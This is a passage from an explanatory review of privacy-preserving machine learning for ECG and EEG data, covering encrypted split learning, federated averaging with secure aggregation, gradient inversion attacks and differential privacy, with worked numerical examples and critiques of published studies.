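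In *Split Ways*, Khan and colleagues acknowledged that sending both gradients leaks the activations, even though they wrote in the abstract that "raw training data privacy is preserved". They sent both to keep the server's weights unencrypted and the number of multiplications low. *A More Secure Split* includes a security proof, but it covers someone who intercepts or alters messages between the hospital and the server, a threat that ordinary encryption already mostly deals with. The proof does not cover the server itself, which split learning is meant to keep from seeing the data.

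In the repaired protocol, the hospital sends only the output gradients. The server multiplies them by the encrypted activations to get encrypted weight gradients, which it cannot read. Nguyen and colleagues report that better packing also made training about six times faster and reduced the data almost 160-fold.

The repair may not fully stop the leak. Updating the weights with encrypted gradients encrypts the weights too, and soon they can't be multiplied any further. The server therefore adds a fixed mask to them and sends them to the hospital, which decrypts them and sends them back. After removing the mask, the server has readable weights from before and after the update. The difference, divided by the learning rate, is the weight gradient that the repair was supposed to hide. If the two sides do this after every batch, as in the published algorithm, the server could try the same attack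 again. Each update is small, so encryption errors might make the result very inaccurate. The hospital could prevent the attack by encrypting the weights again before returning them, but this would mean more work for the server.

The output gradients also reveal the labels to the server, even though the U-shaped design keeps the labels at the hospital. With the loss function in the repaired protocol, the gradient for each type of heartbeat is proportional to its predicted probability, minus 1 if that type is correct. Suppose the network gives the five types probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The gradients are then proportional to 0.6, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Only the correct type has a negative gradient, so the server can identify its position. The server may not know which diagnosis that position stands for, but it can group the heartbeats by diagnosis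 and guess each group's diagnosis from how common the group is.

### Encrypting the server's side

*CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2024) avoids both leaks by encrypting everything the server could learn from. It also swaps which layers each party runs. The server runs the first layers with encrypted weights and sends the encrypted output to the hospital. The hospital decrypts it, runs the last layers, compares the result with the labels and returns encrypted gradients. The server then updates its weights without being able to read them or the gradients.

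This split suits a hospital that wants to store its data elsewhere, since it needs to keep only the keys, the labels and the last few layers. The hospital can leave the stored data unencrypted to save time. Kanpak and colleagues suggest doing so for genetic data, where they consider the diagnosis more sensitive than the genome. Leaving ECGs unencrypted would be a poor choice, because they can identify a person and reveal illness even without a label.

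Kanpak and colleagues report that CURE runs up to 210 times faster than earlier privacy-preserving methods, with accuracy similar to unencrypted split learning. Their software also estimates where best to divide a network, given the hospital's computer and connection. But each layer moved to the server brings back some of the drawbacks of fully encrypted training, including polynomial activation functions and, eventually, bootstrapping. *TL++* (2026) concludes that the overhead is still substantial for deep networks that need many training steps.

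Newer designs try to avoid homomorphic encryption. *TL++* favours secret sharing, because its overhead for additions and multiplications by known weights depends on the number of activations rather than the depth of the network. *Split Happens* (2025) combines U-shaped split learning with two servers and also divides the labels and the error into shares, so neither server alone can read them. *LightSplit* (2026) proposes a lighter defence that uses projections of the activations instead of encryption.

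### When one side breaks the rules

The encrypted protocols from 2023 and CURE all assume that the server follows the rules. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks on split learning, describes what can happen when it does not. In a feature-space hijacking attack, for example, the server sends false gradients that gradually train the hospital's layers to produce activations it can decode. Encrypting the activations makes this much harder, but only if the server has no other way to recover them.

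A dishonest hospital could also corrupt the model by labeling dangerous heartbeats as normal or by planting a backdoor, which makes the finished model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears in an ECG. Khan and Michalas note that the server has trouble detecting such tampering because it never sees the raw data. Encryption makes detection even harder because the server cannot inspect the activations either.

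## Hospitals training an EEG model together without pooling recordings

Federated learning keeps the recordings at each hospital, but a server that receives one hospital's model update can sometimes reconstruct the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server only the sum of the updates. In a 2026 experiment with clinical EEG, the extra calculations took each hospital about a second in total over 100 rounds of training. The researchers simulated the hospitals on one computer, as most studies in this field do.

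### Federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, came from Google researchers in 2017. In each round, the server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it for a few passes through its own data, and the server averages the results. Hospitals with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

Here w_k is the list of parameters that hospital k sends back, n_k is its number of recordings and N is the total for all K hospitals. Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 recordings return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

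Federated training can work about as well as training on pooled recordings. Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, divided 6,294 normal ECGs from PTB-XL among ten simulated hospitals and trained a network to flag abnormal ones. The federated model reached an AUC of 0.782. The paper gives the centralised score as 0.764 in one place and 0.795 in another, so neither method was clearly better. The largest hospital had 2,045 recordings and the smallest had 27, so their models had weights of 32% and 0.4% each time the hospitals' models were averaged.

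### Rebuilding a recording from an update

Some researchers treat federated learning as private in itself. In *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning*, Vincent, Jarwar and colleagues (2026) argue that sending model weights does not compromise privacy because the raw signals stay on the device.

The one-weight model from the section on encrypted training shows why this is not always true. Its input was 2 and its error was −0.4, so the gradient for the weight was −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. Most layers also have a bias, a number added to the result, and the gradient for the bias is the error itself, here −0.4. A server that receives both gradients can divide −0.8 by −0.4 to recover the input, 2.

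Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that the input to any fully connected layer can be calculated from the gradients, whatever the rest of the network is. What this reveals depends on where the layer sits. The simplest network that Akyol and colleagues tested begins with a fully connected layer that takes in all 12,000 measurements of an ECG, so if a hospital sent the gradient for a single recording, the server could calculate the whole trace. If the network's only fully connected layer comes last, the server could calculate only a summary of the signal this way.

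For other layers, the attacker has to search. They start with a random signal x′ and a guessed label y′, calculate the gradient these would produce, and adjust both to bring it closer to the gradient g that the hospital sent:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla \ell(x', y') - g \rVert^2$$

Here ℓ is the model's error. This is called gradient inversion, and when it succeeds, x′ ends up resembling the hospital's recording.

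The attacker needs the current model and one participant's update, as *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) explains. An honest-but-curious server has both. Some attacks also use statistics about the values inside the network, which hospitals may send with their updates.

The search is easiest when the update comes from one recording and one training step. With a larger batch, the gradient is an average, and many sets of recordings could produce nearly the same average. An early method, R-GAP, worked only on single examples, according to *TS-Inverse* (2025), but later attacks have handled larger batches. Geiping and colleagues concluded that averaging over several images or steps does not protect users.

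Others doubt that the attacks work in ordinary training. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) notes that most attacks assume a single training step, whereas hospitals usually take many steps before sending an update. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks become much weaker without their strong assumptions. However, *AGIC* (Xu, Hong and Huang, 2022) rebuilt images from updates that covered several steps, and *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set out to do so under realistic conditions.

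Small hospitals are probably the most exposed. Akyol and colleagues used a batch size of 64, so the hospital with 27 recordings took only five steps per round, each using all of its recordings, while the largest hospital took about 160 steps.

Nearly all this evidence comes from images. *TS-Inverse* describes an attack on models that forecast time series, but published demonstrations on ECG or EEG are hard to find. The closest example is the attack on split learning in the previous section, which recovered a network's activations from the gradients and produced curves that resembled heartbeats. Knowing roughly what a heartbeat looks like, from having seen thousands of ECGs, should help an attacker's search. But it could also lead the attacker to reconstruct a convincing heartbeat that belongs to nobody, so a good test would check whether a matching network links the reconstructed trace to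 the right patient.

### Masks that cancel

With secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose the mask is 5 for the first and second hospitals, −2 for the first and third, and 3 for the second and third.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
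| First | 4 | + 5 + (−2) | 7 |
| Second | 7 | − 5 + 3 | 5 |
| Third | 1 | − (−2) − 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 7, 5 and 0, which add up to the correct total of 12. Real protocols use much larger masks and make the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, so a masked update looks random.

The sum can still reveal an individual hospital's update. If the first two hospitals work together, they can subtract their updates from 12 and learn that the third hospital's was 1. With only two hospitals, each can always work out the other's update, so the method needs at least three, and preferably many more.

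Rajabi and Toorani (2026, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*) built a system of this kind for hospitals. It follows a later design of secure aggregation, in which each hospital shares masks with only a few "neighbours" instead of with every other participant, as in the original version. This saves a lot of work in large groups.

### When a hospital drops out

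If the third hospital loses its connection before sending anything, the server has 7 and 5, which add up to 12, but the sum of the first two hospitals' updates is 11. The extra 1 comes from the masks those hospitals share with the third, −2 and 3, which no longer cancel. The server needs those two masks to correct the sum.

Every hospital therefore splits the key to its masks among its neighbours before each round of training, using Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each neighbour gets a different point on the line. Any two neighbours can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of points needed. Rajabi and Toorani required points from three of a hospital's five neighbours in their smallest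 setup and from six of eleven in the largest.

This creates another risk, because the third hospital's message may only be late. If the server has already recovered that hospital's masks when the 0 arrives, it can calculate 0 + (−2) + 3 = 1, which is the hospital's update. Each hospital therefore also adds a private mask and splits it among its neighbours too. The neighbours help the server recover the shared masks of a hospital that has dropped out, or the private mask of one that has sent its update, but never both for the same hospital in the same round.

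This protection depends on the neighbours being honest. In the smallest setup, a server colluding with three of a hospital's five neighbours could recover both kinds of mask and read the hospital's update.

### Clipping and duplicate patients

Each hospital also clips its update, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a set limit. This restricts how far one hospital can move the model in a round. The limit in the EEG study was 0.75, so a hospital would halve an update of (0.9, 1.2), which has a length of 1.5, to (0.45, 0.6). The hospital then rounds the clipped update to whole numbers, because the masks cancel exactly only in whole-number arithmetic.

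Another optional step avoids counting patients twice if they have been to more than one hospital. Hospitals cannot compare names directly, so each turns its patients' names into rows of ones and zeros called Bloom filters. The hospital breaks each name into short fragments, such as AN, NN and NA for ANNA, and uses a secret key to choose which positions each fragment sets to 1. Similar names give similar rows, so the method can match a name despite a spelling mistake.

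The server compares the rows without access to the names. If one row has 20 ones, another has 22, and they share 18, their similarity is 2 × 18 / (20 + 22) ≈ 0.86. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the server treats the two records as belonging to the same person and keeps one of them.

Rajabi and Toorani could not test this because their recordings came without names. It also has a weakness, since all the hospitals use the same key. If one hospital gave the key to the server, the server could encode a list of names and check which of those people were patients at each hospital. That might be easier than rebuilding an EEG from an update.

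### The clinical EEG experiment

The recordings came from a public collection by Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. The training pool had 2,717 EEGs, about half labelled normal and half abnormal. Rajabi and Toorani used the first ten seconds of each to train a small network with 60,034 parameters. They divided the recordings among 10, 40 or 70 simulated hospitals and trained for 100 rounds. About a fifth of the hospitals in each run tested the model instead of training it.

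| | 10 hospitals | 40 hospitals | 70 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings per hospital | 250 | 30 | 18 |
| Recordings used for training | 2,000 | 960 | 1,008 |
| Accuracy, honest-but-curious version | 79.4% | 70.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy, malicious-server version | 79.2% | 68.8% | 60.3% |
| Time to combine updates, honest-but-curious version | 9 seconds | 25 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Time to combine updates, malicious-server version | 26 seconds | 48 seconds | 76 seconds |
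| Total time without secure aggregation | 1.8 hours | 2.9 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Total time, honest-but-curious version | 2.7 hours | 4.4 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Data exchanged, honest-but-curious version | 0.25 GB | 1.0 GB | 1.8 GB |

The accuracies are averages over all 100 rounds, including the early ones when the model had learned little, so the finished models were probably more accurate. The researchers did not keep the accuracy of the runs without secure aggregation, which would have been the most useful comparison. In principle, secure aggregation could change the model only through clipping and rounding, because the masks cancel exactly.

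The lower accuracy with more hospitals therefore probably has other causes. The 10-hospital runs had about twice as much training data as the others, but that doesn't explain the drop between 40 and 70 hospitals, where the total amount of data rose slightly. Each hospital had fewer recordings, which may have made its updates less reliable. The researchers also ran the 70-hospital version only once.

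The whole run took about 55% longer with secure aggregation, but very little of the increase came from the cryptography. With 10 hospitals, the total rose by almost an hour, while combining the updates took nine seconds. Training time also rose by a third, although the training itself was the same. Most of the extra time seems to come from how the simulation ran. A real network would have its own delays, because the hospitals must exchange several messages in every round.

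With 70 hospitals, the original method took 814 seconds to combine the updates, 16 times as long as when each hospital shared masks with only a few neighbours. The system also sent a modest amount of data. The encrypted split-learning protocol sent 4.49 terabytes in a single pass through its training data, thousands of times more than this system sent in 100 rounds.

The experiment is a weak test of the EEG model. The researchers could not rule out that the same patient was in both the training and the test data. They also took the first 19 channels in each file without checking which electrodes they came from. The system can recover from dropouts and detect some dishonest servers, but the experiment did not test these features because no hospital dropped out and no server cheated. The system cancels a round if more than 10% of the hospitals are missing, so with ten hospitals, a round could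 continue with at most one missing.

### A server that breaks the rules

An honest-but-curious server sends every hospital the same information. A malicious one might tell some neighbours that a hospital had dropped out and others that it had not, to collect both kinds of mask. Requiring shares from more than half of the neighbours to recover a secret already makes this difficult. With five neighbours, the server needs three shares of each secret, so it cannot recover both if each neighbour reveals a share of only one. But if one neighbour secretly gives it a share of both, the server can recover both secrets by getting two more shares of each from the other four.

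The version that protects against a malicious server adds signatures. The server must commit to one list of the hospitals' public keys, and hospitals sign statements about who took part. Each hospital releases its shares only after enough of its neighbours have confirmed the same list of participants.

The server could also announce a false sum. To catch this, another version adds a notary, an independent party that never sees the updates. If the public number is 3, the hospitals multiply their updates by 3 and send the notary the results, 12, 21 and 3, which add up to 36. The check succeeds if the server announces a sum of 12, because 3 × 12 is 36, and fails if it announces 13. A real update has thousands of numbers, and the notary receives only five check values for it, so the notary learns little about the update.

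This makes cheating harder but not impossible. The server knows the public numbers in advance, so it could construct a false sum that passes. The server also tells the notary which hospitals took part, so it can leave one out unnoticed. Adding the notary roughly doubled the data exchanged. In the 40-hospital runs, accuracy was 70.4% without the notary and 77.7% with it, but the notary cannot have caused the difference because it only checks the sum. The researchers did not use the same division of recordings for every version, and the gap shows how much the division can affect accuracy.

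Rajabi and Toorani also cite a 2022 attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the server gets around secure aggregation by sending participants different versions of the model. The server can choose versions that make every update zero except the target's, so the sum is the target's update. The EEG system checks keys, participants and the sum, but not whether every hospital received the same model.

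### Encrypting the updates instead

The server in Yüksel's ECG system, described in the first section, adds up updates encrypted with CKKS. *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026), the journal article on this work, assumes an honest-but-curious opponent and lists gradient inversion among the attacks the system is meant to reduce. The loss in performance depended on how the PTB-XL data were divided among the simulated hospitals.

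| What the participants held | Accuracy | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of data on different patients | 97.8% | 30% |
| Different kinds of data on the same patients | 99.9% | 456% |
| Different patients, plus one participant with ECG features for everyone | 98.2% | 58% |
| A similar mix, where that participant was also the server and held the diagnoses | 97.1% | 1,200% |

The journal article's abstract gives overheads of 30% to 456%, which leaves out the arrangement with the highest overhead in Yüksel's thesis summary. The first row is the closest to the EEG experiment. The accuracies of the two systems are not comparable because the signals and tasks differ.

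Unlike masking, encryption can hide even the sum of the updates from the server, and there are no masks to repair if a hospital is missing. But someone has to hold the secret key, and if all the hospitals share one, any of them could help the server decrypt the others' updates. Encrypted messages are also larger. The 60,034 numbers in an EEG update take up about 0.24 MB with masks, but would take about 6 MB with ciphertexts like those in the encrypted time-series framework.

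Masks look like the better choice for hospitals that hold the same kind of data on different patients, as long as enough hospitals take part and the server is allowed to see the combined model.

### Training on real devices

In *Federated Learning with Gramian Angular Fields for Privacy-Preserving ECG Classification*, Elmir, Himeur and Amira (2025) ran federated learning on three physical machines: a workstation that was also the server, a laptop, and a Raspberry Pi 4. The Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, stood in for a wearable device. They used 26,490 MIT-BIH heartbeats, as the split-learning studies did, and turned each into a small image. The workstation had 50% of the data, the laptop 49% and the Raspberry Pi 1%.

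After ten rounds, the model was 95.2% accurate, though only 82% for one type of early heartbeat. Training took 89 minutes, and the machines sent about 18 MB in total. The workstation alone took 142 minutes and reached 87.3%. The differences in time and accuracy are hard to explain together. With all the data, the workstation should have been at least as accurate as the federated model, and with only its own half, it should not have taken longer.

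The experiment shows that a Raspberry Pi can take part in the training. It provides less evidence about whether the device helped, since accuracy was still 94.6% without it. The machines sent their model weights without secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption, so the server could read each machine's weights.

### Hospitals that differ

Akyol and colleagues varied the number of recordings per simulated hospital in the EEG experiment, but the hospitals were unusually alike because all the recordings came from one collection at one real hospital. Real hospitals also differ in their patients, equipment and ways of labelling. Training at one hospital may adjust the model's parameters to handle the noise of its own machines, while training at another moves the same parameters in the opposite direction, and the averaged model may suit neither.

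One solution is to share only part of the model. *Personalised federated learning for Riemannian and Euclidean EEG decoding* (2026) describes networks in which participants train the first layers together but keep their own final layers. On three datasets of people imagining movements, this was more accurate than centralised training. Participants also share fewer parameters. But a new person needs their own final layers, which are difficult to train without labelled recordings.

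### Poisoned updates

Secure aggregation also makes it harder to notice a bad update. Suppose the third hospital in the earlier example submits 101 instead of 1. The sum becomes 112, and the server can't identify which hospital is responsible. The hospital could be sabotaging the model, or it may have mixed up its labels or electrodes by accident.

If the server could see the updates, it could use the median, the middle value, instead of the average. The median of 4, 7 and 101 is 7, so the extreme value has little effect. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* describes tests of secure aggregation against membership inference and of the median against poisoned data. The two defences are difficult to combine because the median requires the individual updates, which the masks hide.

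Clipping would help only if every hospital did it, and the server cannot check whether a masked update has been clipped. Rajabi and Toorani point to ACORN, a system in which each participant proves that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. ACORN would stop an update of 101 but not a harmful update of ordinary size.

### Permission to take part

Hospitals also need to control who joins and for how long. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose ethics approval expires during a study. If nothing stops the hospital's computer from contributing to the model, the whole study may become invalid. As in the dispute over Foresight, using records for an unapproved purpose is a problem even if the records stay where they are stored.

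Their platform checks each participant's identity, study and approval dates during training, and refuses access if anything is missing. It also keeps signed records of what happened. They installed it at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but tested accuracy in a simulated federation, using 54,446 blood samples from 25 centres in an existing study.

Secure research platforms create another difficulty, because an output check like the one UK Biobank is building has to inspect everything that leaves the platform, and federated learning sends out an update every round. A masked update is designed to look random, so a checker could not distinguish it from an encrypted table of patient records. The platform's operators would have to trust the software that produced the update.

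### What hospital networks use

Zhang and colleagues cite a review that found only about 5% of healthcare studies on federated learning involved real-world deployment. Of the 89 methods they reviewed themselves, 87 had no way to verify the identity of the participating computers.

*Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviews 68 studies and lists data security among the field's challenges. It describes a 2019 study that added differential privacy to federated training on brain tumour scans. The model lost some accuracy but still performed adequately. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, which covers mental health research, found that most studies had no formal protection beyond federated learning itself and that none used secure aggregation.

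These reviews count published research, so they may miss protections in commercial networks. Zhang and colleagues name several working systems, including FeTS, which trains models to outline brain tumours, and a commercial platform from Rhino Federated Computing. Rhino has not published the design of its platform's controls, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Some hospitals have gone further when calculating statistics, which are much easier to protect than the repeated updates of a neural network. Researchers at three French hospital centres (Toulouse, Reims and Foch) compared the care of lung cancer patients before and after the first wave of Covid-19 without pooling the records, and also tested differential privacy. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* describes this as the first real-world study, as far as the researchers know, to combine federated analysis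 with differential privacy.

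## Adding noise to protect individuals in EEG data

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one patient from a published result, such as a table or a trained model. It does this by adding random noise to the result or to the calculations behind it. The method works best with thousands of patients. When two researchers tried it on EEG data from 17 patients, the noise was many times larger than the signal, and a model trained on the noisy data classified everyone as having epilepsy.

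### What epsilon and delta limit

Suppose a hospital has two versions of a dataset. One includes a particular patient, and the other has someone else in her place. A randomised procedure M, which turns a dataset into a published result, is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

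Replacing one patient in the data can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ (delta), where e is about 2.718 and ε is epsilon.

If delta is zero, the privacy is "pure" and the limit is easy to work out. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient took part, or odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the published result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At an epsilon of 1, they rise to at most 2.718 to 9, a probability of about 23%.

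| Epsilon | The odds grow at most | A 10% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23.2% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.7% |

These limits hold for any attack, including future ones, even if the attacker knows every other patient's data. A real attack may achieve far less than the limits allow. The limits don't cover facts about people in general. If a study shows that a certain EEG pattern usually means epilepsy, anyone who sees that pattern in a person's EEG can infer that the person probably has epilepsy, whether or not the person was in the study.

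Delta has to be very small. A procedure that published each patient's full record with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.00001, but with a million patients it would publish about ten records. Researchers therefore usually keep delta no larger than one divided by the number of patients.

### How much noise a result needs

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise drawn from a bell curve. The amount depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most the result can change when one patient's data are replaced. For an epsilon below 1, a standard formula for the noise's standard deviation is

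$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a hospital publishes the average of a measurement from 1,000 patients, where each value lies between 0 and 20. Replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.02. With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the average is still useful. If the hospital instead publishes a separate value for each patient, replacing one patient can change that patient's value by the full 20. The noise has a standard deviation of about 194, which makes the values useless.

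Training a network is closer to publishing averages. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes each training step. The computer picks a random batch of patients and calculates a separate gradient for each one. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, as the hospitals in the previous section clipped their updates. It then adds the gradients together, adds noise, and divides by the batch size B:

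$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

If C is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, ten patients whose gradients all point the same way give a total of at most 10, which the noise can easily distort. A thousand such patients can give a total of 1,000, which the same noise barely changes.

Each training step reveals a little more, so the software keeps a running total of epsilon, called the privacy budget. Simply adding up 1,000 steps with an epsilon of 0.01 each gives a total of 10. A tighter calculation gives about 1.6 with a delta of 0.00001, because the steps are very unlikely to all reveal as much as they could. Choosing batches at random reduces the total further, since an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given patient's data. After training, people can query the model as often as they like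 without adding to the total.

### Protecting the patient instead of the window

Software often treats each row of training data as a separate person. A day-long EEG cut into ten-second windows has 8,640 rows. If the software guarantees an epsilon of 1 for each window, the patient's epsilon is 8,640, because replacing the patient means replacing every window. To give the patient an epsilon of 1 this way, each window would need an epsilon of about 0.0001. A better approach is to combine each patient's windows before adding noise, or to clip the patient's total contribution to each training step.

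The same problem arises with repeated ECGs. Akyol and colleagues' federated system protects single recordings. This differs little from protecting patients in PTB-XL, which has about 1.2 recordings per patient, but hospital collections often have more. In their study of memorisation, Knolle and colleagues trained ECG models with an epsilon of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and compared protecting each recording with protecting each patient.

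When the protection applied to each recording, training on a patient's past ECGs still changed some predictions about later ones, even at an epsilon of 1. At the weakest privacy settings, some predicted probabilities changed by more than 40 percentage points. When the protection applied to each patient, the researchers found at most two affected later recordings in the smaller collection at any setting, and none in the larger one.

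To protect whole patients, the researchers kept only each person's most recent ECG. This cut the larger collection from 6.1 million training recordings to 1.8 million, so some of the accuracy they lost came from having less data. The protection is still incomplete, because a patient who appears under two identities counts as two people, and relatives' ECGs may resemble each other.

### Noise added to 17 patients' EEG features

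In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq and Toorani (2026) tested whether hospitals could share useful EEG data after adding noise. Toorani also worked on the secure aggregation system for EEG described in the previous section.

The data were 122 recordings from 17 patients. The researchers classed five of the patients as having epilepsy because their files mentioned seizures. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and calculated 11 features for each of 33 channels, such as signal strength in different frequency bands. They then averaged the windows to get one row of 363 numbers per patient. The privacy protection therefore applied to each patient as a whole, whereas many studies protect the wrong unit.

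They then rescaled the features and clipped each row to a length of at most 2. The most a row could change was 4, if a row of length 2 were replaced with its opposite, so the sensitivity was 4. They added Gaussian noise to every number, setting the privacy parameter delta to 0.00001.

| Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise | Size of noise relative to signal | Correlation with the original features |
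|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.1 | 273 times | −0.01 |
| 1 | 14.9 | 141 times | −0.01 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 75 times | 0.01 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 34 times | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 19 times | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 11 times | 0.07 |

The noise overwhelms the signal because a row of length 2 is spread over 363 features, so a typical feature's value is only about 0.1. Sadiq and Toorani were also publishing a row for each patient, which is the kind of release that needs the most noise.

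The researchers tested the effect on diagnosis only at an epsilon of 10. They trained a small neural network on data from 16 patients and used it to classify the remaining one, repeating this until each of the 17 had been left out once. They also tried Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve.

| Features | Epilepsy patients identified (of 5) | Other patients classified correctly (of 12) | Accuracy |
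|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 9 | 70.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 5 | 0 | 29.4% |
| With Laplace noise | 3 | 1 | 23.5% |

Even without noise, the network was right for 12 of the 17 patients, which is no better than predicting that nobody has epilepsy. It did identify three of the five patients with epilepsy. With only 17 patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

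The 29.4% looks worse than guessing partly because the researchers chose the cutoff for a positive diagnosis that gave the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. When the features contain no useful information, flagging everyone is a good way to raise that score. The noisy features were probably uninformative rather than misleading.

The Laplace results have no meaningful privacy guarantee. Sadiq and Toorani explain that they used a sensitivity of 4, although a formal guarantee for the whole row requires about 76. The noise labelled with an epsilon of 10 therefore corresponds to an epsilon of about 190. The Gaussian guarantee is also incomplete, because they rescaled the features using medians and ranges from the same 17 patients without adding noise to those statistics.

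The study did not test whether anyone could re-identify the patients, but its noise levels allow a rough calculation. Suppose an attacker has the exact features of two patients and wants to know which of them a noisy row belongs to. If the two patients' rows are as different as clipping allows, the attacker could be right 84% of the time at an epsilon of 10, but only 55% of the time at an epsilon of 1. Noise that ruined the data for diagnosis could therefore still leave a patient fairly easy to recognise, because the attacker can combine small clues from all 363 features, while the network had to learn which features matter from only 16 patients.

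Sadiq and Toorani conclude that hospitals can build this kind of noise into their EEG processing, but its usefulness depends heavily on the settings. They call for larger datasets, repeated runs (they drew the noise only once for each setting) and tests with real attacks. A larger dataset would help most if hospitals published averages or trained a model privately. At an epsilon of 10, the noise needed for an average over 17 patients would be about as large as a typical feature. With 17,000 patients, it would be a thousand times smaller.

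Other EEG researchers add much weaker noise, designed to make networks worse at recognising people while leaving the useful signal intact. Sadiq and Toorani note that this can reduce identification by particular models but gives no formal guarantee against others.

### What private training costs in accuracy

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models often remained clinically acceptable at an epsilon of around 10, especially in imaging. At around 1, many lost a lot of accuracy, and the losses were largest with small or varied datasets.

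| Data | Measure | No noise | Stricter privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.90 | 0.84 (epsilon 0.5) | 0.87 (epsilon 7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 0.997 | 0.92 (epsilon 0.5) | 0.993 (epsilon 8) |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (epsilon 1) | 90% (epsilon 10) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99% | 88% (epsilon 0.9) | 95% (epsilon 7.5) |
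| Skin images | Accuracy | 69% | 43% (epsilon 3) | 61% (epsilon 10) |

The review also lists a study of EEG and other sensor data in which accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points at an epsilon of 1. This may not contradict the Norwegian results, because an epsilon for one window is a far weaker guarantee than the same epsilon for a patient. The review's comparison of accuracies does not show which unit each study protected.

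*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), which trained models on 110,525 chest X-rays, notes that recent studies consistently find a model's initial parameters to be critical. A network pretrained on public images needs to learn less from patient data, and the pretraining uses none of the patients' privacy budget.

A single measure of accuracy can hide the drawbacks of private training. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), private training barely changed the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk (0.898 to 0.896). But two other performance measures fell by 16% and 22%, and the running time roughly quadrupled.

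### Why small groups can lose more

In the earlier example of a training step, the noise had a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a batch has 990 patients with a common condition and 10 with a rare one. The common group can contribute up to 990 to the total, but the rare group can contribute only up to 10, so the noise is half as large as the rare group's maximum contribution. Clipping can make this worse because it shortens the longest gradients the most, and patients the model has not yet learned about tend to have longer gradients because the model makes larger errors on them.

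*Private, fair and accurate* (2023) describes how models already learn less about underrepresented patients and how differential privacy amplifies this. There is little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness, all of which looked at age or sex, and report that several studies found wider gaps between groups. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that private training can preserve or erode fairness.

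Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for patients with the rarest diseases. If only one person in the dataset has a disease, a model with a strict privacy guarantee for each patient cannot learn much about it, because whatever it learned would depend on that person. Patients with unusual records are often the most exposed to membership inference, so the people who most need protection may also get the least accurate predictions. Foresight's developers hoped to improve accuracy on rare diseases by including more people with each one, which would also reduce the accuracy lost to private training.

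### Is an epsilon of 10 good enough?

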